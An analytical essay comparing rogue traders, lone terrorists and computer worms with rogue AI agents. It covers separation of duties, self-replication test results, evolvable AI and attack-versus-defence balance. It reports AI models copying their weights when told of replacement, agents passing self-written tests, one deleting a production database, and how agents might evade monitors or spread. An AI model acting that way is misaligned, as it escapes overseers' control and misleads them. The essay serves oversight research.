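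Famous cases are a poor guide to how often insiders succeed, and the same problem affects any estimate based on known defectors. The famous cases may also mislead us about causes. Barings, Société Générale and UBS all ignored warnings, but banks that never had a rogue trader may ignore just as many. To find out which features matter, researchers would need to compare disasters with frauds that ended early.

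Ordinary checks sometimes work. *Traders Behaving Badly* (O'Donovan, 2004) describes John Rusnak, a currency trader at an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks. In 2001 auditors checked only one of his 63 outstanding option deals, about half of which were false. A back-office supervisor eventually exposed him after noticing two trades without outside confirmation. Outside confirmation is hard to fake if the checker contacts the other party directly.

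### AI agents with an insider's access

An AI agent that can change a program and also edit its tests or logs is in a position like Leeson's, who made trades and ran the back office that recorded them. The usual remedy is *separation of duties*, in which one party does the work and another approves it. Software teams can enforce this by not letting the agent that writes code approve or install it. But an approving agent with the same weights might add little protection, because it could be prone to the same misconduct.

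Once agents write most of a laboratory's code, people cannot read it all. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a day and people check 100 at random. If a defector needs five harmful changes, there is about a 95% chance that nobody reads any of them. It would be better for people to read every change to the tests, logs and permissions, even if they had to skip most of the rest. A defector could still write harmful code elsewhere, but it would have more trouble disabling the checks meant to catch it.

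An AI agent's counterpart to a trader's leverage is a credential that allows much more than its task requires. A password issued for fixing one web page might also let the agent delete a customer database or start thousands of machines. Barings sent money to its Singapore office without matching the office's requests to trades. A company could make the same mistake by approving an agent's requests for computing power without matching them to a known job.

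Good results can mislead an AI agent's supervisors as they misled the traders' bosses. If an agent passes tests it wrote itself, its success rate is no more trustworthy than the profits Leeson reported. A company that widens an agent's permissions after each success may give the most power to the agent that is best at faking results. Managers who depend on an agent's output to meet a deadline have a reason not to ask questions.

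Banks often require traders to take holidays so that a colleague has to handle their trades and may notice something odd. Kerviel's reluctance to take leave came up four times, without consequences. A company could likewise occasionally hand an agent's work to a different model and see whether the records still made sense. This could matter more for AI than for people, because an agent could produce thousands of consistent false records in minutes, whereas the inspectors thought that managing so many false trades was probably a major workload for Kerviel.

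Capital protects a bank from a rogue insider only if the insider can't draw on it. Barings' capital gave little protection because London kept sending money to the man who was losing it. For a company that uses AI agents, the buffer includes backups, spare systems and staff who can work without the agents. A coding assistant that deletes a production database, as one did in 2025, would do little lasting harm to a company with a good recent copy, but it could ruin a company whose only backups it could also delete.

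An alarm also won't help if the harm is complete before anyone can respond. The people outside the Germanwings cockpit had ten minutes and could not prevent the crash, and an AI agent might delete a company's records in seconds. The second person or system has to approve irreversible actions beforehand.

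## How much harm can a lone attacker do before being stopped?

The Germanwings co-pilot was able to kill 149 other people because an airline had put him at the controls of an aircraft. Most people who set out to kill strangers have only what they can buy, build or drive. Public police and court records cover many plots that failed, so terrorism is a better guide than rogue trading to how often a lone defector succeeds.

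### How many plots police stop

*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers extremist crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021. Of 1,201 plots against people or property, about 50% were foiled, meaning police stopped them before the attacker could use a weapon. About 8% failed because the attacker tried but made a mistake or the weapon did not work. About 43% succeeded, meaning the attacker used the weapon, whether or not it hurt anyone. Attackers achieved their immediate goal, such as killing a chosen victim, in about 30% of the plots.

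Plots to kill or injure at least four people were much less successful. *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders* (2023), a briefing from the same research centre, START, gives the outcomes of 439 such plots.

| Outcome | Plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police foiled the plot | 295 | 67% |
| Attack went ahead but hurt nobody | 43 | 10% |
| One to three people killed or injured | 33 | 8% |
| Four or more killed or injured, but fewer than four killed | 43 | 10% |
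| Four or more killed | 25 | 6% |

These figures include groups, but lone actors committed 71% of the crimes Jensen and colleagues recorded for 2011 to 2021, up from 38% in the 1990s.

European figures allow a rough estimate of how often lone actors complete their plots. In 2024, EU countries reported 24 jihadist attacks and foiled plots, 20 of them by lone actors, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. Only six of the 24 were completed, so lone actors completed at most six of their 20, or 30%. The next year there were again 24, and Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) states that lone actors carried out all nine completed attacks, so they completed at least 37.5% of their plots. With numbers this small, the rate can change a lot from year to year.

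Lone attackers are stopped less often than groups. In the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots the untapped data resource*, the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser cites a 2016 study of European jihadists in which 57% of single attackers went undetected, compared with 26% of groups. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports that lone actors in the West are three times as likely as groups to carry out an attack.

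All these rates depend on which plots get counted. An attacker who gives up before telling anyone leaves no record, which makes the success rate look too high. Police may also arrest people who would never have acted, which makes it look too low. Coding decisions also affect the rates. The START briefing implies that 15% of US mass-casualty plots killed or injured at least four people, but Jensen and colleagues put the figure at 9% nine months later. Many databases leave out foiled plots, which would miss 58% of jihadist activity in Western Europe, according to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023).

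### What exposes a lone attacker, and what hides one

A lone attacker has no accomplices whose messages police could intercept, and rarely needs much money. Surveillance first alerted police to only about 2% of the foiled mass-casualty plots in Jensen and colleagues' data. Tips from the public first alerted them to 33%, informants and undercover agents to 25%, and friends or relatives to about 10%.

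The tips came in because attackers talk about what they intend to do. In 48% of the US cases, someone made or implied a threat beforehand, often to a friend, on social media or to an informant. Teenagers seem especially careless. Police foiled 30 of the 31 Islamic State plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace.

Jensen and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a violent plot changed its odds of success. The table applies their estimates to a plot that would otherwise have a 50% chance of success.

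| Feature of the plot | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| An informant knows of it | 7% |
| A bystander tips off the police | 7% |
| It is a bombing or an assassination | 15% |
| The attacker tries to recruit others | 15% |
| The attacker makes threats | 17% |
| The target has little protection | 75% |
| The attacker obtains a weapon | 91% |

These are associations, and some are nearly true by definition, since an attacker needs a weapon to use one. Acting alone made no clear difference once the model accounted for the other features, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an advantage. Lone attackers may do better than groups mainly because they rarely try to recruit others (16% of their plots) and tend to choose simple weapons.

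When people act alone, the plots that could do the most harm are usually the easiest to discover. A large bomb can kill far more people than a knife, but the attacker has to find instructions, buy and store chemicals, and perhaps test the result. In September 2025, internet searches about making explosives exposed two young men in Belgium who were planning an attack. Buying a kitchen knife doesn't attract such attention, and lone actors used bladed weapons in nine of the 12 attacks they completed in the EU that year.

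The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that the average time from first contact with extremist material to an attack fell from 18 months in 2005 to about 13 months in 2016, and that the process can now take only a few weeks. That leaves relatives and teachers less time to notice a change in the attacker.

### A few attacks do most of the harm

On 13 February 2025 a man drove a car into a crowd in Munich, killing two people and injuring 57. Jihadist attacks in the EU killed five people and injured 81 that year, so this attack caused 70% of the injuries. The other eight completed attacks were stabbings.

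Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, found that deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a *power law* once an attack has killed at least ten people. In a power law, the number of attacks that kill at least *x* people is proportional to

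*x*^−(α − 1),

and they estimated α at about 2.4. An attack that kills at least 100 people is then about 25 times rarer than one that kills at least ten, because 10 to the power 1.4 is 25. The share of all deaths in this range that the deadliest fraction *p* of attacks causes is

*p*^((α − 2)/(α − 1)).

The deadliest 10% of attacks would cause about 52% of the deaths, and the deadliest 1% would cause 27%. A short record will probably miss the worst attacks and so understate both the average and the maximum death toll.

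That estimate covers organised groups as well as individuals, and the maximum death toll for lone attackers may be lower. One man killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, and another killed 86 with a lorry in Nice in 2016. In Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, a man set fire to an underground train. Without any further action from him, the fire spread to a second train that pulled in alongside, and 192 people died, many of them on the second train.

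None of these attacks came close to bringing down a state. A government has deputies, courts, an army and millions of employees, and a lone attacker can kill only a few of them before someone intervenes. Killing a leader can still change a country's course. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared assassinations with attempts that narrowly failed, and found that killing an autocrat made a lasting move towards democracy more likely. But someone other than the assassin has to take over the government.

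Takeover requires an organisation that can hold territory and replace its losses. The Somali group al-Shabaab advanced to within 50 kilometres of the capital, Mogadishu, in 2025. Four organisations, including al-Shabaab, caused 70% of the world's 5,582 terrorism deaths that year. Lone actors carried out 93% of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years, but all terrorism there killed 57 people in 2025, about 1% of the world total.

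### When anyone can act alone

People who mean well can also do harm by acting alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) gives an example in which well-meaning scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which is enough to release the information.

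Suppose each person estimates the value of an action and takes it if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. Whether anyone acts depends only on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high with ten people, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand. A larger group therefore behaves like one person who overestimates the action's value by more.

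Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their information and defer to the group, for example by a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before they act alone. Following this advice would sometimes stop a lone dissenter who is right, and people who don't care whether they are right won't follow it. Among those people, the least restrained person decides whether anyone acts, and that person is likely to be less restrained when more people have the means.

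Copies of one AI model make correlated mistakes, so each additional agent running that model would not add an independent chance of error. But one user's unusual instructions may be enough to persuade an agent that a harmful action is justified.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, misjudged the risk and released the first program to cause a major outbreak on the internet. It was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and moving between computers set up to accept each other's logins without a password.

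Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing itself. An administrator could have kept it out by making the computer always report that it had one, so Morris programmed the worm to install itself anyway one time in seven. The appeal court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Copies accumulated until computers slowed to a halt.

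When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, but that figure is little better than a guess.

Within about 12 hours, programmers at Berkeley had worked out a way to halt the spread, and most sites recovered in a few days. The worm had a fixed set of ways into a computer and could not find new ones, so it stopped spreading once administrators closed them. Later that month the US Defense Department's research agency funded a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such emergencies, because people had struggled to warn one another over the network that the worm was blocking.

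### SQL Slammer

On 25 January 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, spread too fast for any human response. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet of data. Earlier worms had to wait for a reply from each computer they tried, but Slammer sent copies of itself to random addresses as fast as the connection allowed.

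*Inside the Slammer Worm* (David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs how the Slammer computer worm spread. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, which would take about ten hours at Code Red's initial rate and less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's.

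At that rate, a defence that acted one minute after the first infection would have faced about 130 infected machines, rising to about 18,000 if it acted after two minutes. Network operators took hours to block the worm's traffic. By then it had disrupted Bank of America's cash machines, flights, and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

Slammer slowed down partly because it spread so fast. Its traffic clogged the links it needed, and it soon ran out of new machines to infect. Restarting a computer removed it, because it existed only in working memory, but an unprotected machine could be infected again. It carried no instructions to delete or steal anything, so most of the damage came from congestion. Defenders contained Slammer but didn't eliminate it, and security companies were still detecting its traffic in 2016.

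Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the outbreak, but many administrators had not installed it. Later that year the company moved to a regular monthly schedule for security updates, and in 2004 it began turning on the Windows firewall, which blocks unexpected connections, by default. Measures like these work however fast a worm spreads, because they are in place before it arrives. They still depend on people installing them, and the WannaCry worm of 2017 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

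### Harm per attacker and speed of response

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how much harm one attacker can trigger and how fast that harm happens compared with the response.

| Case | Harm | Time taken | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2025 | 2 killed, 57 injured | Seconds | Arrest at the scene |
| Norway, 2011 | 77 killed | About three hours | Police reached the gunman over an hour after he began shooting |
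| Morris worm, 1988 | Perhaps 6,000 computers | Overnight | First fixes in about 12 hours |
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | Ten minutes | Blocking took hours |

The Munich driver acted faster than anyone could respond, but one car can do only limited harm. Slammer was both fast and widespread, and luckily it only copied itself. If its author had added an instruction to erase each machine's data after ten minutes, no human team could have prevented the erasure.

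How much harm an AI agent can do depends heavily on its access, and one that administers a large network could do more damage than Slammer did. Unlike either worm, an agent could also change its methods after defenders closed its first way in. Agents can also help people do more harm. Europol reports that terrorists have used AI applications for preliminary research on attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in 2026.

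An agent's speed falls somewhere between a person's and a worm's. An agent can complete in seconds a step that would take a person several minutes, but it has to read and reason between steps, which Slammer did not. Its weights also take much longer to send than a 376-byte worm. A 500-gigabyte file takes over an hour at a gigabit per second, so an agent that had to copy its weights to each new computer would spread at something like Code Red's pace. It could spread much faster if it started new instances where the weights were already loaded, or wrote a small worm and sent that instead.

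Human attackers tend to become easier to catch as they plan more harm, but this tradeoff may not hold for AI. A person who wants to kill hundreds usually has to do suspicious things first, such as buying chemicals, and might tell a friend. An agent might gain enormous reach from one stolen password without doing either. However, a company can record much of an agent's written reasoning while the agent runs on the company's machines, whereas a lone attacker's thoughts leave no trace.

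## Can AI systems copy themselves and evolve as cells and species do?

Unlike SQL Slammer, an AI agent that spread by copying its weights would need machines powerful enough to run it. A population of such agents could last without human help only if its members could obtain the weights and computing power, install a working copy, keep it running, and pay for anything they could not steal.

### How far AI agents get

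The UK AI Security Institute tested many of these skills separately in 2025, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of meeting it at least once in ten independent tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently on the other tasks.

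Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, tested the first three steps together in May 2026. They told agents to break into a test computer and set up a working AI model there. The percentages in the table come from these tests and exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Step | Latest results |
|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Anyone can download an open model. Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights |
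| Obtain computing power | Open models took full control of the test computer in 36% to 81% of runs |
| Install a working copy | Open models succeeded in 0% to 33% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81% |
| Keep it running | No success rate against active defenders |
| Pay | No success rate |

Claude's success rate at setting up a working model rose from 6% of runs with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% with Opus 4.5 and 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the model Claude set up was Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, so any further copying would depend on Qwen's abilities. Qwen3.5-122B refused to take part in 77 of its own 124 runs and succeeded in 19% of the rest, or 7% of all runs.

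Some models have tried to copy themselves without being instructed to. Air and colleagues cite two examples. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the models they tested attempted it under operational pressure. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told of plans to replace them.

Much less is known about the last two steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test of whether agents copy themselves when an automated process keeps shutting down their services, but that process is a simple timer, which is easier to outlast than a security team. On payment, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) reports that people have begun using agents for trading and freelance jobs. This shows interest in agents that earn money, but not that the agents make a profit.

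*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It weighs two 2025 studies with conflicting results. Neither showed AI systems copying themselves for long against realistic obstacles. The Palisade results go further than both, since the agents had to break into the test computers first. But each computer had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences.

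Developers' safety policies now give this ability less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI still studies it but no longer makes releases depend on it.

### How scarce chips limit growth

In one Palisade trial, an agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

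The same model succeeded in a third of its runs in the main tests. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each running copy would make a new one about every 2.7 hours. Under the birth and death model, the lineage would certainly die out if defenders removed copies within 2.7 hours on average, and could grow if they took longer. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only 6% of the time on the third computer in a chain. At that rate, defenders would have about 15 hours on average to remove each copy.

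If each copy made another every 2.7 hours on average and none were removed, there would be an average of a million copies after about a day and a half. But each copy needs a suitable computer. Qwen3.6-27B ran on an A100, a specialised data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Qwen3.5-122B needed two of the newer H100 chips. Most computers have no such chips. If a flaw affected 75,000 machines, as many as Slammer infected, and one in a thousand had the right chip, the agent could make only 75 copies, however fast it worked.

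The largest models need far more hardware. *The Next Ecology* (2026), a forum post, puts the cost of the hardware to run one at about a million dollars. The owner of such expensive hardware also has a good reason to check what it is doing.

This limit is weakening as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B on half as many chips. At two bytes per weight, a common format, its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. A gigabit connection can send that in about seven minutes, so finding a chip to run a model of this size is a bigger obstacle than sending the file.

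### When copying becomes evolution

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI systems may soon evolve in Darwin's sense. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, their conditions for such evolution are that units multiply, pass on their traits and vary, and that some variants do better than others. The copies in the Palisade chain met only the first two conditions. They had the same weights and the same instruction, so there were no differences for selection to act on.

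The paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a *breeder scenario*, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection comes from an open environment, and people lose control of it. A company that tests a hundred versions of an agent and keeps the best at fixing bugs is a breeder. If the versions instead copied themselves onto any computer they could enter, the most common version would soon be the one best at getting in and staying there, even if it could not fix bugs.

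Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, shows how programs can evolve without a person choosing which ones reproduce. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Although nobody had programmed them to do so, some evolved into parasites that relied on neighbouring programs to do part of the copying. The neighbours evolved resistance, and new programs then exploited the parasites.

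Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding livestock. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control on reproduction favours the variants that get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. It also argues that a defector need not be clever, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals.

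The comparison with invasive species comes mainly from press coverage. TechRadar used it in the headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, and *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) applied it to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The comparison suits the early stages, when a rogue AI has to arrive somewhere and establish itself, but drug resistance is a better guide to what might happen once defenders respond.

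### Inheriting what an agent has learned

A cell can pass on a lucky mutation that helps it survive a drug, but not anything it has learned. An AI agent that works out how to avoid a monitor could record the method in notes that its copies receive, or train it into their weights. Biologists call this the inheritance of *acquired traits*. Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to also borrow useful code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria and cancers reuse programs already in the body's DNA.

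Suppose a new defence can stop 999 of 1,000 defectors. If they are cells, the survivor would have to rebuild the population by dividing. But a population of AI agents with a shared memory might not shrink at all, because the one that finds a way around the defence could tell the others before defenders reach them.

But exact copying also exposes the defectors to correlated failure, so one fix may stop every copy. They could avoid this by making themselves different from one another. Retraining a model usually takes much more computing power than running it, though, so a lineage short of chips could change its notes more easily than its weights.

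According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still maintain AI systems and that developers' policies still limit open-ended evolution. They describe AI as a possible "major transition", a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life. In *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks is unconvinced because the trends they cite also occur in ordinary evolution.

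In its announcement, the institute also claims that an efficient self-copying system will "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to survive. That would follow only if nothing stopped the system's growth first. Copies confined to a few thousand stolen chips would be expensive and perhaps dangerous, but they would not use up the world's electricity.

### Are AI systems domesticated?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI systems are domesticated. According to an article from Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. Developers decide which AI models to keep, and customers mostly want obedient ones, so selection should not favour selfishness.

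In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry applied this to the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the PNAS paper's main examples, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. He considers it breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive. Müller and colleagues had objected that anybody can copy and modify an open model. Boudry replied that dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that a criminal who selects an AI for hacking is a breeder too. He may be right to call this breeding, but that would make little difference to the criminal's victims, and criminals are the breeders most likely to let an AI loose.

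The domestication argument fits today's commercial models well, but the Palisade chain is harder to classify as domesticated or feral. A person gave the first instruction, and the researchers could end the trial, as they did after the third copy. In between, nobody decided which copies would reproduce.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited the Palisade work in July as evidence that AI can already make unauthorised copies of itself. They also cited Pan and colleagues (2025) for copying without explicit prompting. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Palisade's researchers had told their agents to break in, and the October review rates the Pan study only "weakly plausible". Müller and colleagues concede that neither result came from evolution, but argue that such abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible.

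The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that developers select against it by retraining models that deceive people. Müller and colleagues answer that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), grants this but points out that breeders also bred dogs without knowing anything about genes. Unlike dogs, however, some AI models already suspect when they are being tested, so retraining may remove only the deception that developers detect.

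### What if some AI systems go feral?

Boudry thinks that AI systems will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them, and that people would then struggle to eliminate them. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs hunt the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

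That is truer of species that have lived together for a long time than of newcomers. Guam lost most of its native forest birds to one introduced snake species. Boudry mentions that humans hunted several large mammals to extinction, but replies that a feral AI would face competition from friendly ones. His argument therefore depends on those friendly AIs being willing and able to fight the feral one.

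A reader of his essay argued in his favour on different grounds, that feral dogs still behave more like dogs than wolves because they descend from animals people bred. A feral AI might likewise keep some of its safety training. But dogs cannot retrain themselves, and people have removed safety training from open models with little effort.

Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under complete human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell when a system is getting close to evolving. They would check five things:

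- whether it can start new instances by itself
- whether changes to its memory, code or instructions persist
- whether it can produce new variants
- whether some variants have an advantage
- what access it has to computers and other outside systems

An agent that can start new machines but loses its memory each time would meet the first condition but might fail the second. Rana and Singh would also require developers to record each system's ancestry, which could help defenders find the relatives of a system that went rogue.

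### Forecasts of self-sustaining populations

Most forecasts are vague about dates. Müller and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that evolvable AI may emerge "soon". *Self-Sovereign Agent*, from the same month, calls agents that can support themselves financially a "near-term possibility".

*The Next Ecology*, which appeared later in 2026, predicts self-replicating weights by the end of 2027. It draws on an answer from the forecasting service FutureSearch, which considered such a threat plausible by late 2027. Palisade had already shown self-replication in a laboratory, so the prediction presumably concerns uncontrolled replication on the internet. The post argues that the open model Kimi 3 is already capable enough to be such a threat, and that the remaining obstacle is cost.

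It also suggests that a model could plausibly earn enough in a month to pay for its own subscription. But a subscription buys a small share of a company's machines, while an independent copy would need a chip to itself. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, running one copy for a 30-day month costs $1,440, and running two costs $2,880. An agent that earned $200 a month could pay for many subscriptions but could rent the chip for only about four days. An agent that stole its computing power would avoid the rent, but it would have to keep finding new machines as their owners discovered it.

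## Is it easier for one AI to attack than for many to defend?

A rogue AI on stolen computers would have to keep evading the computers' owners, who could use AI to look for it. Yann LeCun expects good AIs to win such contests. In an interview with TIME, he argued that society stays safe if "the good guys" progress faster than the bad guys. He wants companies to release their models openly so that the bad guys "always trail behind".

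He has also argued that criminals lack the means. According to Business Insider, he told Wired that they would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, somewhere nobody could detect them. That may be a fair guess for training a powerful model, but running one takes far less. In the Palisade trial, an agent needed only one suitable chip for each copy of itself.

Luke Muehlhauser quotes an earlier version of the argument, which LeCun described as not really serious. In it, LeCun argued that a specialised AI built only to destroy a malevolent AI would win if both had the same computing power, because the malevolent AI would have to use some of its computing power to take over the world.

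A fuller case for the defenders would add that well-behaved AIs would probably outnumber a rogue one, have more combined computing power and act together. LeCun doesn't make these claims in the TIME interview, but his comparison with police and armies suggests them. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which no AI would have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. He seems to think that defenders don't need a monopoly on weapons as long as they are stronger than the attackers.

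### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

His first objection is that attack may be easier than defence. Someone who releases a new virus needs only one that spreads. The defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. A smarter AI might design the vaccine in a day, but testing and manufacturing it would still take time.

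Byrnes also doubts that the defenders would have enough resources, because most well-behaved AIs will have other work to do. If a million of them face 1,000 rogue instances, but only one in 1,000 works on defence, there are only as many defenders as rogue instances.

People also may not trust the defensive AIs. To stop a rogue AI on other people's computers, a defensive AI would need the power to enter those computers and shut programs down. If nobody can verify that the defensive AI is safe, people could reasonably refuse to give it that power. Byrnes adds that responsible people would be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively.

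The July 2025 forum post that called defence a "many-to-one" problem similarly argues that the law would constrain defensive AIs more than a rogue one. A defensive AI has an owner, whom courts can hold liable if the AI breaks into someone's computer. One that worked for a security company could protect the company's clients but do little elsewhere. One that worked for the police could act only within their territory and only after a crime. An army's AI could act abroad, but might start a war. A rogue AI could ignore these limits, hack servers anywhere and hire people with stolen money.

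But the law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, work with the authorities and ask a cloud company to switch off a machine. If the rogue AI is acting against its owner's wishes, the owner can give defenders permission to stop it. The hardest case is when the owner wants the AI to take over or doesn't believe it is dangerous.

Byrnes concludes that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society probably won't be enough. He sees three other possibilities: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct, or building a massive defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these. His conclusion depends heavily on the first objection. If defence were much easier than attack, a few defenders with limited powers might be enough.

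### One attacker against many points

In October 1984 the IRA bombed a hotel in Brighton but failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Afterwards it said, "we have only to be lucky once". A defender who has to protect many points faces the same problem, because an attacker needs to get through at only one of them.

A defender who wants a 95% chance of holding every point can accept a 5% risk of failure if there is only one point. With ten points that fail independently, the risk at each must be no more than about one in 200, and with a thousand, about one in 20,000.

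More resources can lower those risks, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose the attacker puts all its effort into one point, while the defenders have *R* times as much effort and spread it evenly over *k* points. Suppose also that the attacker's chance of success equals its share of the total effort at the point it attacks. That chance is

1/(1 + *R*/*k*) = *k*/(*k* + *R*).

| Points to defend (*k*) | Attacker's chance if defenders have 10 times its resources | Attacker's chance if defenders have 1,000 times its resources |
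|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

Greater numbers and computing power protect the defenders only if their advantage is large compared with the number of points they must defend. To keep the attacker's chance of success down to 10%, they need nine times the attacker's total resources at each point.

Defenders who learn where an attack is coming can move their effort there, and AI defenders could do so in seconds. Defenders can also protect many points with one piece of work. A programmer who fixes a flaw in a web browser writes the fix once, however many people use the browser. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post, gives the example of formally verified software, where a mathematical proof rules out a whole category of flaws without anyone finding each one. However, the post argues that defenders broadly need all the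 capabilities of the attackers, so a weak AI could not protect people from a strong one.

An attacker may also have to succeed at many points. Suppose an attack takes eight steps, and each has a 20% chance of alerting someone. The attack goes unnoticed only about 17% of the time, compared with 80% for an attack that takes one step. Long, ambitious attacks therefore give defenders more chances to respond, provided that somebody can act on the alarm before the harm is done.

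### Why the balance differs by domain

A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. The 2025 post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, although it describes its ratings as speculative. Seizing territory or building an army of robots, by contrast, takes time and is hard to hide.

Averaging over these domains would be misleading. If a rogue AI could take over through biology alone, excellent computer security would not stop it, unless that security kept the AI from reaching a laboratory. But if the AI needed to win in several domains, defenders could stop it by winning in any one of them.

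Some people doubt that AI will change the balance between attack and defence for long, because new weapons have rarely done so. The share of the world's population that dies in war has varied enormously over several centuries, but shows no clear trend. A state that invents a powerful weapon can expect its rivals to copy the weapon, so the state has a strong reason to develop a defence as well.

Critics reply that deaths in war do not measure how easy it is to attack. Defenders had the advantage for much of the First World War, yet millions died in the long stalemate. The balance between attack and defence also depends on who is fighting whom. Many societies have lost everything to a stronger neighbour, and were not helped when that neighbour later had to defend itself.

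A temporary advantage could therefore be enough for a rogue AI if it led to permanent control. The AI might also need less protection from its own weapons. An army that poisons the air endangers its own soldiers, but the poison wouldn't directly harm an AI. The AI would still depend on people for electricity and repairs until machines could do that work, so the threat is greater in a highly automated economy.

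Some critics add that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. This is weaker evidence, because the distribution of war deaths is heavy-tailed, so one or two extreme wars can look like a trend.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

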